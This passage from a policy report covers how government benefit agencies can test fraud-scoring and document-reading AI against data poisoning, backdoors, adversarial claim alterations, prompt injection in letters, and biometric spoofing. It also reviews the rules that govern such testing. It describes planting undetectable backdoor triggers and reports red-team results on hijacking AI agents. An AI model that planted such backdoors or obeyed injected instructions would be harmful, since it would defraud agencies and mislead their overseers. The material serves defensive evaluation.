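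The results on tabular data are worse. Tajalli and colleagues tested spectral signatures on the assumption that the reviewer knew exactly what share of the rows was poisoned and could delete 1.5 times that many. Even with this advantage, the method failed in more than 75% of cases in the settings they considered least favourable to the attacker. They also used Google's commercial AutoML service to train a census-income model on poisoned data. The trigger worked 98% of the time, and the service gave no warning.

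Reviewers can use trigger reconstruction on a finished model without its training data. For each possible result, a program searches for the smallest change that would push nearly every case to that result. If one result needs a much smaller change than the others, the model may have a backdoor. Tajalli and colleagues adapted a well-known version, Neural Cleanse, to tabular data. None of their backdoored models reached the alarm level of 2, and the highest score they reported, 1.91, belonged to a clean model.

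Most models in that test scored about 0.67, whether clean or backdoored. For models with two possible results, this follows from how the score is calculated. It compares the distance of each result's change from the median with the typical distance from the median. Two values are always equally far from their median, so both results get the same score whatever the model has learned. A fraud model that sorts claims into regular and irregular has only two results, so a reviewer should give no weight to a clean report from this version of the method.

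TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that started in 2019, tested detectors on finished models because it assumed that buyers often cannot see the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's internal numbers. It is fast, but works best when the model is small and the reviewer has similar models for comparison. Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, but it takes far more computing. Detectors that worked on images often failed on language and needed significant work to adapt. An agency should expect similar failures and adaptation work with claims data.

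The detectors also had more difficulty with unreliable triggers in one contest. Four teams had perfect scores on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with weaker triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier contest on question answering, weaker triggers made little difference to detection. Unreliable triggers matter for benefit systems because a fraud ring that files hundreds of claims could profit from a trigger that works only half the time.

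A detector may find a trigger that no attacker planted. Reese and colleagues report that models can develop similar weaknesses by learning false shortcuts from ordinary data. They also describe completely removing a backdoor as an unsolved problem. If the agency finds a backdoor, training a new model on data it can trace would be safer than repairing the old one.

### Poisoning a copy on purpose

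The agency can also measure how much damage an attack would do, whether or not one has taken place. Engineers copy the training table, add or alter a fixed number of rows in one group, retrain the model, and count how many of that group's irregular claims it now misses. They repeat the test with more rows, other groups and other kinds of attack. The test requires full access to the data and the training program, and enough reliable test claims in each group to measure the result.

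The figures of 21 flipped labels and 101 truthful claims are based on the assumption that the score depends only on the care provider's record. A test on a copy would replace them with measurements of the agency's own model.

The result depends heavily on which rows the reviewer changes and how the effect is measured. When Nassiri and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in network-traffic data, both tabular foundation models they attacked still classified more than 99% of cases correctly. At 20%, one classified 98.9% correctly and the other 88.2%. An agency that got similar figures for its own model might conclude that it can tolerate 10,000 false labels, even though 21 well-chosen ones could hide a provider. The reviewer has to concentrate the changes on small groups and measure the results for those groups.

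The test covers only the attacks the testers try, so if they need 101 rows to hide a provider, a more skilled attacker may need fewer. The test also cannot show whether anyone has already poisoned the original table.

But it can help the agency set limits. The agency could cap the number of new claims from one source that enter a single retraining, or require an official to approve any change that moves a whole group across the threshold. The second rule would keep the ring's provider from going from 40% to 8% unnoticed. It would also delay the change for a provider that had honestly reformed, but an official could check the reasons and approve it.

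### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training rows into separate parts, using a rule that depends only on each row's content. They train one model on each part, and the models vote on every new case. Adding or removing one row changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning result leads by enough votes, no attack below a certain size can overturn it, whatever the added rows contain. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger works only when the training data has been poisoned.

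To guarantee a result against 400 added rows, the agency would need at least 801 models, all voting the same way. The attacker could then turn 400 votes and still lose by 401 to 400. But dividing 100,000 claims among 801 models gives each model about 125 claims, of which about six are irregular, and that is too few to learn what irregular claims look like. Many of the models would probably call almost everything regular. The certificate covers only whether poisoning can change a result, so it would also apply to the models' shared wrong answers on irregular claims.

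Levine and Feizi's experiments show the same trade-off. When 60,000 handwritten digits were split among 1,200 models, each model was right only 77% of the time, but their vote was right 96% of the time, and half of the test images had a guarantee against 448 added or removed training rows. On small colour photographs, which are harder to classify, a vote of 50 models was right 70% of the time, and half of the images had a guarantee against only nine added or removed rows. Both datasets have plenty of examples of every class, unlike fraud data.

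Smaller attacks are easier to defend against. Altering a row counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so protecting against 21 flipped labels takes 85 unanimous models with about 59 irregular claims each. Levine and Feizi also have a version that protects only against false labels. It lets every model use all the rows without their labels, and it needs only 43 unanimous models, each with the labels of about 116 irregular claims. An agency that mainly feared corrupt investigators could consider this version, but it would not protect against added claims.

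Even this version would lose what the agency knows about the care provider. Splitting the provider's 100 claims among 43 models gives each model two or three, too few to learn that 40% of the provider's claims are irregular. Voting resists the attack partly because small groups of records have little effect on the result. An agency that wants its model to learn from 100 records has to accept that 101 others can outweigh them. A better algorithm may not remove this trade-off. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture is true, splitting and voting comes within a constant factor of the best protection any defence can offer.

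The NSA's joint guidance also recommends combining several models, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. That is true only if the models learn from different rows of training data. The trees of a random forest all draw on the same table, and in Alparslan's experiments one false copy was usually enough to mislead the forest. The guidance suggests adding more clean data too, which helps only if the new records concern the group under attack.

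### When the supplier withholds the data and the model

If a supplier keeps both the training data and the model's internal values secret, the agency can still submit claims and read the scores, but it cannot do most of these checks: tracing rows, re-checking labels, looking for unusual internal values or retraining a copy.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that querying a model cannot rule out a backdoor. They describe a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a loan model. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature. The signature can be concealed in small details of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount. If it is valid, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise the model behaves exactly like an honestly trained one. To find even one application on which the two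 models differ, the bank would have to forge a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. Further training by the bank may not remove the backdoor.

A second proof covers the case where a reviewer can see the whole model and its training data. It applies to two kinds of model, and the dishonest company tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof assumes that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems, an assumption some modern cryptography also relies on. It does not cover decision-tree methods such as XGBoost. Both proofs concern a dishonest trainer, not a claimant who adds rows to the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces.

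The signature method also requires an input large enough to hold a signature. A typical signature takes hundreds of bits, and the pence in a monthly amount provide fewer than seven. A form with a dozen short fields may be too small, but a scanned letter has plenty of room.

A simple trigger on a short form can still be hard to find by querying. Suppose a form has 12 fields with 100 possible values each. To try every combination of values in any two fields, the reviewer needs at least 10,000 test claims. Covering three fields takes at least a million, and covering four takes at least 100 million. Each test claim also has to look irregular enough to get a high score without the trigger, or the reviewer would not notice the score drop. Such a search can rule out the triggers it covers, but not a longer one that the supplier may have chosen, even if a million test claims get normal answers.

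The agency can still submit its own trusted claims and count the errors for each group. It can also change details that should not matter, such as the pence, and see whether the score moves. Rounding amounts to whole pounds before sending them would remove a trigger hidden in the pence, though a supplier who knew about the rounding could use another field. Finally, the agency can resubmit a fixed set of test claims after every update, in line with the joint guidance, which calls for a new validation whenever new data enters a model. If the scores change without explanation, the agency has grounds to question the supplier. Unchanged scores are weaker evidence, because a planted trigger would not affect claims that don't contain it.

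For everything else, the agency relies on what the supplier tells it. The guidance advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that the supplier's systems are free from known compromised data. Such a certificate gives the agency something to enforce if the supplier concealed a problem, but a supplier that never looked for poisoned data could sign it honestly.

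## How a review tests a model against adversarial inputs

An agency that buys a model it cannot inspect internally can still test how easy it is to get altered claims past the model, because the test needs only claims and the model's answers. Reviewers at the hypothetical agency would use a copy of the model and old claims whose outcomes they know. This avoids filing false claims or delaying payments to real claimants.

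### Deciding what the attacker may do

The reviewers start with a threat model narrow enough to test. For example, the attackers might be clients of one care provider who bill for more hours than they receive. Together they can file 20 claims a year. They learn only whether an investigator contacts them, and they tell each other which claims led to an investigation. A separate test could cover an attacker who has stolen a copy of the model and can score unlimited versions of a claim.

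The reviewers then list the fields these people can change and what each change costs, as in the earlier table for a home-care claim. The figures need not be exact. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) points out that a defender needs only a lower limit on the attacker's costs, since a model that withstands attacks at that cost also withstands the same attacks when they cost more.

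An attacker may need to change only a few fields that are cheap to alter. In one test on online payments, an attacker who could change only the card type, email domain and device type reversed a neural network's answer in almost every case.

The people who built the model should not set or mark this test alone. An Australian government standard, *Adapt test strategies and practices for AI systems*, requires agencies to maintain a degree of independence between testers and developers and to keep formal test data separate from development data.

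### Running the attacks

Random changes to the permitted fields make a good first attack because they show how often a claim drops below the threshold by luck. Fraud investigators can then try tricks they have seen in real cases. If these simple attacks work, the agency can fix the problem before paying for more elaborate ones.

A computer search comes last. Kireev and colleagues designed one that changes one field at a time, each time making the change that moves the score furthest for its cost. In the home-care example it would probably pick the older bank account, then the telephone call, and stop at 18%. The search uses only the model's scores, so it also works on tree models such as XGBoost. It usually found an attack that cost the same as the one found by a slower search that always finds the cheapest. In a few cases its attack cost more than 100 times as much, so a test can make an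 attack look more expensive than it is.

The reviewers also have to check that someone could submit each altered claim. If they check only at the end, a vulnerable model can look almost immune. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *FraudBench* with loan applications in which the instalment has to match the amount, interest rate and term. When they attacked a neural network without regard to such rules and discarded the invalid applications afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained. When they instead recalculated the instalment after every step and changed only fields that a borrower could influence, they produced 2,832.3 successful attacks on the same model, all of them valid.

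Some rules are not written down. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to find them in the data by looking for combinations of values that rarely occur together. Such rules can be too strict, because an honest person in unusual circumstances may have a rare combination. The safest final check is to enter the altered claim in a test copy of the agency's form and see whether the form accepts it.

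A weak attack can make a model look safe. Earlier researchers had concluded that consistency rules protect models, because no more than 60% of their attacks succeeded under one set of rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues used a better attack under the same kind of rules, and 87.6% of their attempts succeeded.

### Measuring the damage and the side effects

Suppose the reviewers use 10,000 claims that the model has never seen, including 500 irregular ones. They attack the irregular claims that the model flags, then repeat the test on a version of the model with a defence added. All the figures in the table are invented.

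| Claims flagged | Original, no attack | Original, attacked | Defended, no attack | Defended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular (of 500) | 300 | 180 | 285 | 260 |
| Regular (of 9,500) | 900 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The attack success rate is the share of correctly flagged irregular claims that get through after the attacker alters them. For the original model, it is 120 out of 300, or 40%. The rate excludes the 200 irregular claims that the model missed, because they got through without an attack.

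Accuracy under attack is the share of all claims the model still gets right. The attack lowers accuracy only from 89.0% to 87.8%, because most claims are regular and nobody altered them. The share of irregular claims the model catches is more informative, and it falls from 60% to 36%.

The cost per successful attack depends on whether the attacker pays for failed attempts. If each altered claim costs £50 and 120 of 300 get through, the attacker spends £15,000, or £125 per success. Kireev and colleagues average the cost over successful attacks alone, which would give £50. Their method suits an attacker with a private copy of the model, who can test claims on it and file only those that succeed.

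The defence lowers the attack success rate to 25 out of 285, or about 9%, but it sends another 100 honest claimants to an investigator, whether or not anyone attacks. It also misses 15 irregular claims that the original model would have caught in ordinary use.

The agency's 20% threshold implies that missing an irregular claim is as bad as four needless investigations. If each needless investigation counts as one point, the defence makes results 160 points worse if nobody attacks (15 × 4 + 100) and 220 points better if everyone does (80 × 4 − 100). The defence is therefore worth having only if more than about 42% of the irregular claimants whom the original model would flag alter their claims to avoid it, which an agency looking only at the attack success rate would miss.

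### A pass mark based on losses

A rule such as "fewer than 5% of attacks may succeed" means little until the agency works out what 5% would cost. Let *N* be the number of attacks it expects in a year on claims it would otherwise flag, *L* the average loss when one succeeds, and *B* the yearly loss it is prepared to accept. The highest acceptable success rate is then

*r* = *B*/(*N* × *L*).

A claimant who overbills by eight hours a week at £20 an hour costs the agency £8,320 a year. If the agency expects 200 such attacks and will accept a loss of £100,000, the pass mark is 6%, and both versions of the model fail. The number of attacks is the least certain figure in the calculation, and 2,000 attacks would lower the pass mark to 0.6%, so the agency should calculate the pass mark for several estimates of that number.

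It can also reduce the loss from each successful attack rather than the success rate. If it checked every provider's visit records after three months, that loss would fall to £2,080 and the pass mark would rise to 24%. The defended model would then pass, although it would be no harder to mislead.

Chance also affects the result. In a test of 300 attacks, 18 successes would be exactly 6%, but the true rate could easily be higher. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 6%, the agency can allow no more than 11 successes. If some claims are worth far more than others, the agency should also add up the money lost, since a low success rate could hide a few very expensive failures.

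### What a clean result proves

Suppose 300 random attacks all fail. If the true success rate were *q*, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *q* is just under 1%, so the reviewers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 random attacks, all of them failures.

The calculation assumes that the attacks are independent and that future attacks are drawn in the same way. If a review tests thirty versions each of ten claims, the 300 attacks are not independent, because a claim that resists one change may resist the others for the same reason. Even a 1% success rate may be too high when attackers can easily try many times, since an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

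Real attackers search for inputs that work, so they can find ones that random testing misses. Suppose only one in 10,000 versions of a claim gets past the model. The reviewers' 300 random attempts would find no such version 97% of the time. An attacker who can see the scores may find one by changing one field after another, and can then reuse it with a success rate of nearly 100%, even though the random test correctly indicated that such versions are rare.

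Finding no successful attack with a strong search is better evidence of robustness than finding none with random changes, but the result covers only the fields, costs and number of tries that the reviewers allowed. The record of failed attacks should therefore list those limits, and the agency should repeat the test when it retrains the model or opens a new way to apply.

### Letters with hidden instructions

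Document readers are harder to test because a letter can contain almost any wording. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an AI agent that handled emails and files, using a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The strongest attack already in a public test set worked 11% of the time, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop attacks for this particular model, and had an 81% success rate on tasks they had held back. The model is now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, but an agency that ran only the public tests on a new model could also underestimate how often attacks would succeed.

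CAISI also repeated each of five attacks 25 times, because a language model can respond differently to the same text. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With an independent 57% chance on every attempt, almost every attack would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries, so some attacks must have been much harder than others. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each harmful result separately. A rare success may matter more than a common one if it does more damage.

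For the invented agency, reviewers could plant wording in care providers' letters, with a separate version for each result an attacker might want. They would develop the wording on half the letters, test it on the other half, and run each letter several times. They should check both the caseworker's note and the case record, because the note may read normally even when the hours stored in the record are wrong.

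A reviewer with little time should start with attacks that have already worked against resistant models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attack attempts by over 400 people against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but some failed far more often than others, and more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that worked on the resistant models often worked on less resistant ones too, but not the other way round.

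An agency can try to recognise hidden instructions or limit what the language model can do if it follows one, and these defences need different tests. A filter for suspicious text can both miss attacks and stop honest letters. If 100 of 100,000 letters contain attacks, a filter that catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly stops 1% of the honest letters will catch 99 attacks and delay 999 honest claimants.

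To test a limit, the reviewers can assume that the model does whatever the attacker wants and see how much harm follows. For example, they can enter false hours themselves and check that the comparison with the provider's invoice catches them. An attacker's wording cannot give the model a permission that the surrounding software withholds, unless that software has a flaw.

In June 2026, NIST publicised a mathematical argument by one of its scientists against relying on guardrails, which are filters and similar rules. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. He concludes that every fixed set of guardrails will let some harmful prompt through, and he extends this to real language models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. The argument is about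 prompts to language models and does not cover a short claim form, where reviewers may be able to try every version.

Vassilev's practical conclusion goes further than his proof. The statement that no checker can verify is about the length of the shortest program that could produce a given prompt. From this he concludes, in a single sentence, that there are prompts that defeat any policy. A guardrail that rejected every letter would stop every attack, although no agency could use it. The proof also doesn't provide a way to construct a successful prompt or show how often one would occur.

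NIST advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. CAISI's experiments support that advice more directly than the theorem does.

### Faces and identity documents

In a presentation attack, someone holds a photograph, mask or screen in front of the camera. In an injection attack, they replace the camera's feed with prepared video. Holding things up to a real phone tests only the first method, so the review also needs a test in which the video bypasses the camera.

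The US Department of Homeland Security has tested commercial identity checks at a facility in Maryland. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, products that detect presentation attacks varied widely in effectiveness. As a group, they did far worse than face matching but better than the checks on identity documents. The results suggest that most of the document checks performed very poorly, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

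An attacker with a synthetic face and a matching forged document therefore only has to beat the two weaker parts of the check. The agency has to test the whole sequence with that combination. Multiplying the separate error rates would be misleading if the same people are good at both forging documents and deceiving cameras.

Results for faces also depend on which impostors the testers choose. A criminal looking for a face to match a stolen passport would not pick one at random. For the median system, impostors demographically similar to the real person were about 11 times as likely to pass as impostors picked at random, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

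One of the 18 products in the presentation-attack test let through no attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. The limits on 300 clean trials apply here too. An agency would also need to know how many genuine users the product turned away, because a product that rejected everyone would also let through no attacks.

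### Defences and what they cost

The most direct defence is to remove the fields that an attacker can change. Kireev and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy. Accuracy barely fell for detecting automated Twitter accounts, but it fell from 75.5% to 68.5% for online payments. For home loans, where they assumed that applicants could change 28 of 33 fields, it fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above guessing.

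Verifying a field keeps its information in the model. The agency could get the age of a bank account from the bank instead of the claimant, though that would not stop someone from using an older account. Verification helps most when the model relies on the verified fields. In the payments data that Zeng and colleagues used, blocking changes to fields that an attacker could not realistically control cut valid successes from 93.7 to 4.3. In the loan data, the same step did not help because the fields that borrowers could still change were enough to mislead the model.

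Developers can also restrict how the model uses a field. In a monotonic model, the score can move in only one direction as a field rises. If billing for more hours can never lower the score, an attacker cannot avoid detection by adding hours and has to give up money instead. The restriction does not help with the telephone call, where neither answer is naturally riskier, and it prevents the model from learning about any fraud that is more common among small claims. Simpler models can also be more resistant, but they may be less accurate. On the payments data, attacks on logistic regression succeeded at least 50 percentage points less often than attacks on the neural network, but logistic regression was right only 62% of the time before any attack.

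Adversarial training did best among the defences that Zeng and colleagues tried on neural networks under realistic limits. They scored each model on how well it ranked the target cases ahead of the rest, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking of the loan data would score about 0.20. The attack lowered the undefended model's score from 0.308 to 0.105, worse than random, while the adversarially trained model scored 0.316 under attack. Cutting off extreme values before they reached the model left the score at 0.105. However, the researchers trained and tested the adversarially trained model on the same type of attack, so a different type might lower its score more.

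Kireev and colleagues found that a model trained to resist attackers with a $10 budget let attackers with $1,000 make large profits. On the home-loan data, training that treated every attack as equally important sometimes increased the profit of attackers who chose the most valuable cases. Training that took the value of each case into account worked better. Their method requires a model with gradients, which rules out XGBoost.

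Limiting repeat attempts hinders attackers who learn by submitting real claims. If an altered claim has a 5% chance of success, ten independent tries raise the chance of at least one success to about 40%, and a computer search may need thousands of scores from the model. But an agency that blocks repeated claims from one device could shut out an advice centre that files for many clients, or a family that shares a phone. The limit also has no effect on somebody who has stolen the model.

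Human review can stop an attack if the alteration looks odd to an official. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) cites supporting research with a major bank, but notes that nobody had compared the various measures of how noticeable an alteration is with people's judgement. An older bank account and a telephone application would not look odd to anyone, so the official has to check the hours of care to catch that attacker.

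Checking claims at random is an inefficient way to do this. In the invented test, the original model under attack passes 8,920 claims, of which 320 are irregular. A 5% random check would catch about 16 of them and put about 430 honest claimants through an investigation. Under the agency's own four-to-one weighting, the harm from those investigations far outweighs the direct benefit of the irregular claims caught. Random checks can still be worthwhile because they reveal the kinds of irregular claims the model misses.

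## What the rules demand before deployment

Few rules require agencies to run the tests described so far. Some governments order their agencies to test a model before using it but don't specify which attacks to test for. Others name the attacks, but only in non-binding guidance. Guidance that uses the word "must" can look binding even though agencies are free to ignore it.

### Four strengths of rule

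The strongest kind of rule legally requires agencies to test for named attacks, so an agency that measured only accuracy would break it. The closest examples are Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act, which names data poisoning and adversarial inputs, and US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence act, which names several attacks but covers only the military.

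Some binding rules require agencies to test their systems but let them decide what to test for. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) imposed this duty on US federal agencies in its 2025 instruction, M-25-21, and the Treasury Board of Canada imposed the same duty in its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Two general security policies also fall into this category: OMB's *Circular A-130*, the source of the authorization to operate, and *Secure by Design*, which covers central government in Britain.

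The Australian Government's *Statement 28*, part of a technical standard on AI, recommends that government agencies conduct adversarial testing. The British government's *AI Playbook* gives departments more general advice about attacks on AI.

Voluntary guidance has no force until an organisation adopts it or a buyer writes it into a contract. Examples include Britain's code of practice on AI cyber security and the control overlay that NIST is drafting for predictive AI.

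| Instrument | Strength | Attacks named | In force | If an agency fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | Binding, named attacks | Data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs | From 2 December 2027 | Orders to correct or withdraw the system; each country decides whether to fine public bodies |
| US Congress, section 1512 | Binding, named attacks, military only | Prompt injection, model tampering, supply-chain attacks and others | December 2025; policy due June 2026 | No penalty stated |
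| Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21 | Binding, general | None in the required practices | April 2025; practices due April 2026 | It must stop using the AI |
| *Circular A-130* | Binding, general | None | Current version 2016 | The system may not operate |
| Canada's directive | Binding, general | None | 2019 | Measures chosen by the Treasury Board |
| *Secure by Design* | Binding, general | None | 2024 | No penalty stated |
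| Australian Government, criterion 104 | Recommendation | Poisoning, backdoors, evasion | 2025, for agencies that adopt the standard | It can still meet the standard |
| *AI Playbook* | Recommendation | Poisoning, prompt injection and others | 2025 | None |
| British code on AI cyber security | Voluntary | Poisoning, prompt injection and others | 2025 | None |
| NIST, predictive AI overlay | Voluntary, draft | Poisoning, evasion | Not in force | None |

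None of these is a binding duty that names data poisoning, applies to benefit systems and is already in force. The AI Act will come closest when its rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

### What M-25-21 requires of a benefit system

OMB gave federal agencies 365 days from April 2025 to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, for example, a person's rights or access to government services. OMB presumes AI is high-impact when agencies use it this way to decide applications for critical benefits, check continued eligibility, detect fraud against government services or set penalties. The presumption also covers face matching and similar checks that control access to benefit accounts.

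An agency can rebut the presumption, but an official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the output is not a principal basis for the decision, and the agency must publish a summary. The chief AI officer can overrule the official at any time.

If the invented agency were American, it would have a weak argument that its fraud model is not high-impact. The investigator's findings, not the model's score, decide whether a claimant gets paid, but opening an investigation is itself an action that affects the claimant, and OMB allows AI to count as high-impact even when a person oversees the decision. The agency would have a stronger argument for a language model that only copies the hours of care from a provider's letter. But a prompt injection in that letter could change the payment, so the part of the system most exposed to attack might not be subject to the minimum practices.

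An agency must test high-impact AI before deploying it, and the tests must reflect the results the agency expects in real use. The agency must also prepare plans to reduce the risks and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the AI's purpose, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and when the agency will reassess the system.

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment and notes any concerns or gaps. The official who accepts the risk must receive those comments before signing. But the reviewer can't block the system and isn't required to know anything about attacks on machine learning.

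The required practices mention neither data poisoning nor adversarial testing. An agency that measured its model's errors on a random sample of old claims could reasonably say it had tested the model. The only minimum practice that refers to security is ongoing monitoring after deployment, in which the agency looks for harm to the AI's performance and security.

M-25-21 does mention attacks later, where OMB lists how risks arise. The list includes "adversarial evasion or manipulation", such as someone deliberately making AI misclassify an input. This describes the claimant who switches bank accounts and applies by telephone. An agency that takes the list seriously would include such a claimant in its tests, but OMB does not require tests based on the list.

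The same passage excludes risks to the security of training data. It still counts inaccurate output as a risk, whatever the cause, so an agency would have a reason to act if it noticed that its model had stopped flagging one care provider. But the agency would have no instruction to look for the 400 truthful claims that caused the change.

OMB probably left out data security because other federal policies already cover it. For example, AI systems still need an authorization to operate under *Circular A-130*. But a conventional authorization review would miss the ring's claims because they involve no improper access.

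M-25-21 gives agencies a chance to close this gap. It required them to revisit their cybersecurity policies, including those on system authorisation, within 270 days and update them where necessary. OMB did not specify what the updated policies should contain, so an agency could add a check for poisoned data or decide that its existing process was good enough.

An agency whose high-impact AI does not meet the minimum practices must safely stop using it. This sanction is stronger than anything in the Australian or British advice, but the agency enforces it on itself unless OMB requests the documents and finds them inadequate. OMB also states that M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a claimant investigated because of a poisoned model would need another legal ground for a challenge.

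### Suppliers, pilots and waivers

Some agencies cannot see the code, model or data behind a product they have bought. OMB still requires them to test it, either by submitting cases and observing the answers or by giving test data to the supplier and receiving the results. These methods can measure ordinary errors and some kinds of evasion, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that they cannot rule out a backdoor. If the supplier runs the test, the agency must also rely on it to report the results honestly.

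OMB encourages agencies to record where the data used to build a purchased model came from, but does not require it. It also advises them to make sure that suppliers have not trained the model on the test data, which would make the model look better than it is. Attack tests can mislead in the same way, because a supplier that has seen the altered claims can train the model to catch those specific claims.

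An agency might download a free language model without going through procurement and use it to read claimants' letters. OMB's 2025 memorandum on language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, recommends that agencies set up procedures to check such models against M-25-21 before use. It mainly covers political neutrality and accuracy, not attacks.

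Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. People affected should be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum number of cases or months for a pilot.

This exemption matters more for a system that learns from its own cases. Suppose the invented agency piloted its model for three months, then trained the full version on the investigators' findings. A ring that filed truthful claims during the pilot would influence the deployed model. The agency would have to test the full version, but that version could pass an ordinary accuracy test with the ring's claims still in its training data.

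A chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system, but cannot delegate this power. The officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary where the law allows, and confirm every year that the waiver is still valid.

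The Department of Homeland Security gave its chief AI officer broader power in September 2026. The officer can now waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. One ban stops officials from denying government benefits solely on the basis of AI output. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He pointed out that a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and has no expiry date.

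The new power does not extend to law or government-wide policy, so it should not let the department avoid the tests in M-25-21. To waive those tests, the chief AI officer would still have to meet OMB's conditions and report the waiver. But a department that wrote its own, stricter rule on poisoning tests could use a clause like this one to waive that rule for a single system.

### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

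M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, which required agencies to document the provenance of any data used to train or operate AI that affected people's rights or safety. If agencies could not get the data from a supplier, they had to obtain a description detailed enough to meet this requirement. M-25-21 still requires a summary of the data and of how the agency or supplier collected and prepared it, but does not require the impact assessment to include provenance.

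M-24-10 also connected the AI review to system authorisation. An independent office had to examine the impact assessment and test results, and the agency had to use this evaluation in an existing approval process, such as the authorization to operate. Chief AI officers were to help other officials judge authorisations with AI risks in mind, so an official who knew about poisoning could have raised it before approval. M-25-21 keeps an independent reviewer but treats accepting AI risk as a separate process.

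The older memorandum, M-24-10, was not much stronger on attacks themselves. It recommended that agencies "monitor and defend the AI from AI-specific exploits" as part of monitoring. It mentioned red teaming only as something agencies might require in contracts for generative AI, and its examples of risks were discriminatory, misleading and unsafe outputs. The 2025 change removed a duty to trace training data, but M-24-10 had not required agencies to test for poisoning.

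The rules for pilots changed more clearly. M-24-10 let agencies skip the minimum practices while they evaluated a product they were not otherwise using, or tested a system under controlled conditions. It encouraged agencies to run pilots as the last stage of testing but gave pilots no general exemption.

M-25-21 remained in effect after President Trump ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order leaves existing documents as they are unless an agency or a new law changes them, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026). For now, the new term covers the same technology, as National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026) explains, though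 the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

As of early December 2026, OMB does not appear to have issued a memorandum replacing M-25-21. Searching for both terms would help anyone checking for one later.

Another executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), directs officials to prioritize defending civilian government systems against cyber attack. It also sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models. It does not require an agency to test its own fraud model against poisoning or evasion.

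### The states that run benefit programmes

State governments deliver many American benefits. They decide food-stamp claims, for example, although the federal government sets the main rules and pays for the benefits. M-25-21 covers federal departments, agencies and government corporations, and the AI that others use on their behalf. It does not list state governments, so the risk scoring that Nevada buys from SAS for food-stamp decisions would not normally fall under it.

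A state must follow its own laws, the conditions of its federal funding and its contracts. For programmes funded by the federal health department, such as Medicaid, federal regulations require states to review the security of their computer systems every two years. These reviews cover subjects such as equipment, software, staff and emergency plans. A state could include poisoned training data under data security, but the regulations predate the problem and do not mention it.

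Some states have written rules for their own use of AI. A 2023 Connecticut law requires state agencies to assess AI systems for unlawful discrimination before using them. Such an assessment might catch a subpopulation attack that raised false positives among one ethnic group. It would probably miss an attack that hid one provider's irregular claims, because nobody in a protected group would be worse off.

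The June executive order tells federal officials to make cybersecurity tools easier for states to obtain, but it imposes no duties on the states. A federal department could go further and make adversarial testing a condition of funding for state benefit systems, a condition that M-25-21 does not set.

### NIST's unfinished overlay

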